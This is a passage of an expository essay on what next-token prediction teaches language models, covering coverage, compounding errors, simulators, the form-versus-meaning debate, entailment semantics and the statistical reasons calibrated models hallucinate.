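*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a different reason why loss can be a poor guide. Later training can only strengthen good answers that the model already produces sometimes, so it depends on how much probability the model gives them, which the paper calls coverage. Suppose one model gives the right answer to a problem a probability of 1%, and another gives it a probability of one in a million. In a hundred attempts, the first model will produce at least one right answer 63% of the time, and the second almost never will. Their losses on that answer differ by 13.3 bits, which would be negligible in an average over a million tokens. The parity networks had good coverage even though their most probable answer was no better than chance, because a quarter of their sampled answers used the right method.

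*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal pre-training loss have equal abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their size, architecture or tokens differ. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' results, although their networks were tiny and trained on artificial text. Loss may well be a good guide to an ordinary language model's average ability without reflecting particular abilities or how well the model will respond to more training.

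### Do errors compound?

A well-known objection concerns generation instead of training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a model which writes one token at a time is bound to drift off course. In the form that Bachmann and Nagarajan give the argument, each token has a small probability ε of being wrong, so the probability that a text of T tokens contains no errors is

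(1 − ε)ᵀ

With an error rate of 1%, that is about 13% after 200 tokens.

The loss does add up in this way. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the source's probability for a whole text and the model's. By the chain rule, it is a sum with one term per token:

log [p(x₁ … x_T) / q(x₁ … x_T)] = Σ log [p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

If we average both sides over text from the source, the left side is the excess loss of the whole text and the right side is the sum of the excess losses of its tokens. An excess of 0.01 bits per token therefore adds up to 100 bits over 10,000 tokens.

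If every text from the source has some property, such as being a valid proof, a model with a gap of 100 bits might produce a text with that property as rarely as once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. LeCun's formula describes the case in which fatal errors account for the whole excess. Putting 1% of the probability on them adds 0.0145 bits per token, or 2.9 bits over 200 tokens, so the chance of avoiding them is 2 to the power of −2.9, the same 13%.

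But the excess can also be harmless. Suppose a writer chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at every step, and a model uses probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. The model's excess is also about 0.01 bits per token, or 100 bits over 10,000 tokens, but nothing it writes is wrong. The total excess limits how far a long text can go wrong, but doesn't determine whether it will.

The formula also assumes that an error can never be undone. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of tokens but then has a 10% chance of recovering at each later token. In the long run it is off course about 9% of the time, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check the output and go back when it finds a mistake. Their own networks hardly suffered from compounding. Given the right first node, they completed paths of 40 nodes with very high accuracy.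 They failed at choosing the first node, and checking can't help a model that hasn't learned which choice is right.

The performance of AI agents in 2026 counts heavily against the strong form of the argument. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, even a 50% success rate requires fewer than one fatal error per 140,000 tokens on average. Either the agents make very few serious mistakes or, more plausibly, they repair most of them. They still write one token at a time, so generating text that way can't be the obstacle.

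It is much less clear how much next-token prediction contributed. These systems were also trained further, including with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, which directly rewards a model for noticing and fixing its mistakes. They also run code and read the error messages. Models may have learned to recover from errors during pre-training, since human text contains plenty of corrections, but teacher forcing never makes a model continue from its own mistakes.

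## Whether text leads back to the world or only to its writers

Othello transcripts, taxi routes and simulated orbits come directly from the domain that researchers hope a network will represent. Human text depends on its writers, who may be mistaken, joking, selling something or leaving out what every reader already knows. The next-token loss therefore rewards modeling what people write, and rewards modeling the world only where that helps predict their writing.

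How much modelling the world helps a predictor depends on the text. The compiler of a weather log or a list of football results adds almost nothing to the facts, so a predictor gains by modelling weather or football. One good model of gravity helps it predict stories about dropped cups, physics textbooks and astronauts' diaries, because gravity shapes all three. A horoscope depends far more on the habits of astrologers than on what later happens to its readers.

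### When most texts are wrong

Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon repeat the myth that it is, and the rest deny it. The best prediction gives the myth a probability of 0.7, with an average loss of 0.88 bits. A predictor that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 would lose 4.66 bits on average, because it would lose 6.64 bits each time a writer repeated the myth. More text of the same kind wouldn't change this, since the average loss is lowest when the prediction matches the distribution of the texts, whether or not they are right.

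Information about which claims are true can still improve the prediction. Suppose the 70% are careless writers, who always repeat the myth, and the 30% are careful writers, who never do. On other subjects, careful writers get a fact right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%. If a writer has already got three such facts right, the probability that the writer is careful rises from 0.3 to 0.71, and the probability of the myth falls to 0.29. The predictor is averaging over a hidden cause as usual, and here that cause is the writer's reliability. It needs some way to recognise the correct claims, but it doesn't have to represent them as true, because it would do just as well by learning which claims tend to appear in the same documents.

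Text can also misrepresent the world because of what writers leave out. Suppose 5% of sheep are black, and writers mention the colour of half the black sheep they describe but only 1% of the white ones. Then 72% of the sheep whose colour appears in print are black, and the best predictor gives "black" that probability wherever a writer is about to name a sheep's colour. To recover the 5%, the predictor would also have to infer how often writers mention each colour. The 72% alone fits many combinations of sheep colours and writers' habits, including a world where 72% of sheep are black and writers mention both colours equally often. Other texts, such as a farmer's flock records, could distinguish between these possibilities.

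### One predictor, many characters

An influential 2022 account describes models like GPT-3 as simulators. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined an agent that pursues a goal, an oracle that answers questions truthfully, or a genie that carries out orders. A model trained only to predict text is none of these, though with the right prompt it can produce text that resembles the work of any of them.

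The account compares the trained model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things that obey those laws. A prompt sets the starting conditions, and sampling one token after another carries the text forward. A failed exam is evidence about the student, not about the laws of physics that governed the student's pen. Likewise, a wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt selected rather than a limit of the model. One user got a wrong answer from GPT-3, then told it to simulate a much smarter version of itself and got the right one. Testing a model with a single prompt can therefore underestimate its abilities.

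The mixture over authors describes the same selection by evidence, but the simulator account puts more emphasis on prompts that no one has written before. Words combine into far more situations than any training set contains, and a model that has learned how they combine can continue a conversation between people who never met. A better predictor doesn't have to produce wiser characters, because predicting a confused writer well means reproducing the confusion. The same model can also continue speeches on both sides of a debate.

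On this view, the goals belong to the characters in the text, so asking what the model wants is often a mistake. Pre-training doesn't reward the model for steering a text towards something easier to predict, because under teacher forcing its output never becomes its input. Later training on human ratings makes the helpful assistant its usual character.

Critics objected that the training objective doesn't determine how the trained network works. If simulating means running a copy of the writer forward in time, it's often a poor way to predict. For example, it wouldn't help predict the web page of products and their prime factors, because the writer started with the factors. Defenders replied that only the text moves forward, and that the network supplies the rule for each step without having to contain a copy of the writer. That answers the objection but makes the account less informative,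 because it now describes only sampling from a learned distribution, which would apply equally to a network that used shallow patterns. A network might also have goals even though the loss doesn't reward having them, since the loss leaves much of its behaviour undetermined.

### What the objective says about the inside

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) makes a similar argument against dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that the brain seems to learn largely by predicting its next sensory input, a theory called predictive coding. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult adding numbers just carries the one. Similarly,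 a network that learned by predicting tokens may contain steps that look nothing like guesses about tokens.

One of Alexander's examples is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The network represents its position in the line as a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and it compares such quantities by rotating the curves, a method nobody could have deduced from the loss function.

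The argument works well against the claim that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor, because how a system learned doesn't limit what it learned. For the same reason, the argument can't show that any particular network has a world model, though Alexander thinks this is probably the case. The comparison with the brain is also incomplete, because a pouncing tiger causes the next sights and sounds itself, whereas the next word in a story about a tiger depends on the writer, who may never have seen one. Alexander leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for a later essay.

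### The case that form isn't enough

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, they distinguish form, the observable marks of language, from meaning, the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. A language model's training data contain only form. In one of their thought experiments, a deep-sea octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people talking. Bender and Koller doubted that the octopus, having no experience of life on land, could convincingly take over one speaker's part.

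Another of their examples is a learner that sees a lot of code but never sees a program run. Nothing in the code seems to state what it does. The usual reply is that programmers also write tests. A line that sets x to 3, followed by a line asserting that x equals 3, is evidence about what assignment means, because programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how much can be learned from such evidence. They imagined a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, far more information than real text offers. The learner must use this information to build a representation of each expression, from which someone could work out whether two expressions are equal in any context.

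If every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the target, then represents the target by that string's position. For example, "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" get the same number because the search stops at the same string for both.

The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that each contain a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Every program tests whether some visible number n is less than M. If a learner checks values of n up to 1,000 and every test comes out true, M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the test would come out false at n = 1,001. However many checks the learner makes, some finite M would give the same answers, so no finite number of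 checks can establish that M is infinite.

The proof requires perfect answers for numbers of any size. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M by repeatedly halving the range, with about 20 questions. A person who saw only the same tests couldn't tell a huge M from an infinite one either. The difficulty therefore comes as much from finite evidence as from having only text. The researchers expect natural language to be harder than their invented languages but don't claim to have proved anything about it.

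In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues found no definitive reason why future models couldn't come to understand language, but also no assurance that they would.

### Meaning from what people bother to say

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) took a more optimistic view in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, responding to Bender and Koller's statement that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They studied entailment, in which sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not vice versa.

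They started with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) = p(x, x)

so that after x, the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats. A speaker who knows the number can say "at least one", "at least two" or "at least three" whenever it is true, and can always end the text. After "at least two", the probabilities of "at least one" and of a repetition are both 0.30. After "at least one", the probability of "at least two" is only 0.16, compared with 0.39 for a repetition, because John may have just one cat. Someone who knew only the probabilities could tell which sentence entails the other.

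Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that they try to be informative without saying more than they need to. In the paper's version of this idea, a sentence becomes more probable the more new information it gives the listener, and less probable the more effort it takes to say. Entailment then holds exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

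where "end" means that the speaker stops. Each side compares saying y with stopping. If x entails y, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

The result assumes a language model with exactly the right probabilities. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 trained on, for four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A trained model can generalise beyond counts, but the formula also needs the probability that someone says y twice in a row. People rarely do that, so an error in this probability barely affects the loss. In an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances, Merrill and colleagues could identify entailment better than chance from the predictions of a model that used only the previous two words.

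If the theorem holds for human speakers, an ideal predictor of their text would encode which sentences follow from which. It need not encode which animals are cats, or which sentences are true, since the speakers in the proof need only believe what they say. Bender and Koller define meaning as a connection between language and something outside it. Relations among sentences don't supply that connection by themselves, so the disagreement is partly about the word "meaning".

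### The test came out backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by the difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the equation above. The score should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise.

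On the broad collections of sentences, the score distinguished entailment from other pairs well above chance, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences had higher scores, so they were more probable than the theory predicted. The reversed test generally worked better for models that predicted text better. In one 12-billion-parameter model, it improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training. When entailment depended on "and" or "or", however, the original direction worked better.

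The likely explanation is that people repeat themselves, for example by restating a point when they explain it, and that the models learned this habit, which the theory left out. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that followed from the five before them. After manual checking, these made up 0.24% of the sentences sampled from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a collection of news articles. Under the theory, a speaker who could say something new and informative should produce such a sentence less than once in 10,000 attempts.

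This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the models' probabilities reflect relations between the meanings of sentences. An entailed sentence usually shares its topic and many of its words with the sentence before it, which could raise its probability even if the models don't represent entailment. The reversed test did beat a baseline based on sentence length, but that baseline doesn't control for shared words.

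### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor will sometimes produce falsehoods of its own, even if every training document is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that no one can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof relies on a method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for estimating how much of a source is still unseen. Suppose ten documents each state one fact, and the facts are A, A, A, B, B, C, D, E, F and G. Five of the ten documents contain a fact that appears only once, so the method estimates a 50% probability that the next document will state a new fact. (Ten documents are far too few for a reliable estimate.) A good predictor must therefore give about half of its probability to statements that weren't in the documents.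 Since it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that half goes to false statements.

The theorem requires the model to be roughly calibrated. Among the statements to which a calibrated model gives some probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. If n is the number of training documents, then with a probability of at least 99%,

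rate of falsehoods ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / falsehoods) − 7 / √n

Suppose there are a million documents, half of them with a fact that appears nowhere else, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact. If the miscalibration is 0.02, the hallucination rate is at least 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 47%. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many facts are missing from the documents, and the model may remember all of those it saw correctly.

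Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Their bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, which a model can learn as a rule. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to published articles, because most articles are mentioned in many places. Those errors must have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

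A model that only repeated its training documents would avoid falsehoods, but it would assign zero probability to the first new fact it met, making its loss infinite. A model that minimized the loss exactly would also avoid falsehoods, since it would match a source that states only truths, but it would have to know every fact the source might state, such as what each person had for lunch. The theorem therefore describes what a learner can do with a finite sample. To predict well, such a learner should spread probability over the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, but sampling then presents one of them as a confident statement.

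The confidence comes from the writers. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it. A predictor without that knowledge does best by giving each of the 365 dates an equal probability, at a loss of 8.5 bits. Giving "I don't know" a probability of 90% would be more honest, but obituaries almost never say that, so the predictor's loss on the date would rise to 11.8 bits.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to questions and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". They showed that a model writes false statements at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is true, provided that it is well calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Here, the model counts as judging a statement true if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold.

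They also derived a tighter bound for arbitrary facts. The earlier bound is useless for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates, so it subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82. The new bound subtracts only 2/364 and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If 20% of a hundred million training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, a perfectly calibrated model must answer at least about 18% of such questions wrongly. They describe a calibrated learner with an error rate close to 20%, so no one could prove a much higher minimum.

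Other errors do not come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". The related model R1, which spells the word out letter by letter first, answered correctly.

### Why the guessing survives later training

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid all false answers if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". They blame continued guessing on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains.

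"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 80% confidence then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with 60% confidence loses 0.6 and should abstain. The paper recommends that the main benchmarks adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if most other tests reward guessing.

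This is an argument about incentives, and they didn't train models under different scoring rules to test it. Other researchers put more weight on human raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also criticises benchmarks, but adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Models trained on their ratings learn to sound sure, so changing the benchmarks alone might not stop this.

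*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, which comes from Xu and colleagues' 2024 proof that no language model can match every computable truth on all inputs. This conflicts less with the database example than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the right answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues count only false statements.

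Models also seem to have some of the information they need to abstain. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can partly judge their own answers. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after reinforcement learning. Pre-training can therefore teach a model how uncertain an answer is, even though much of the text it learns to predict came from people who already knew the answer.
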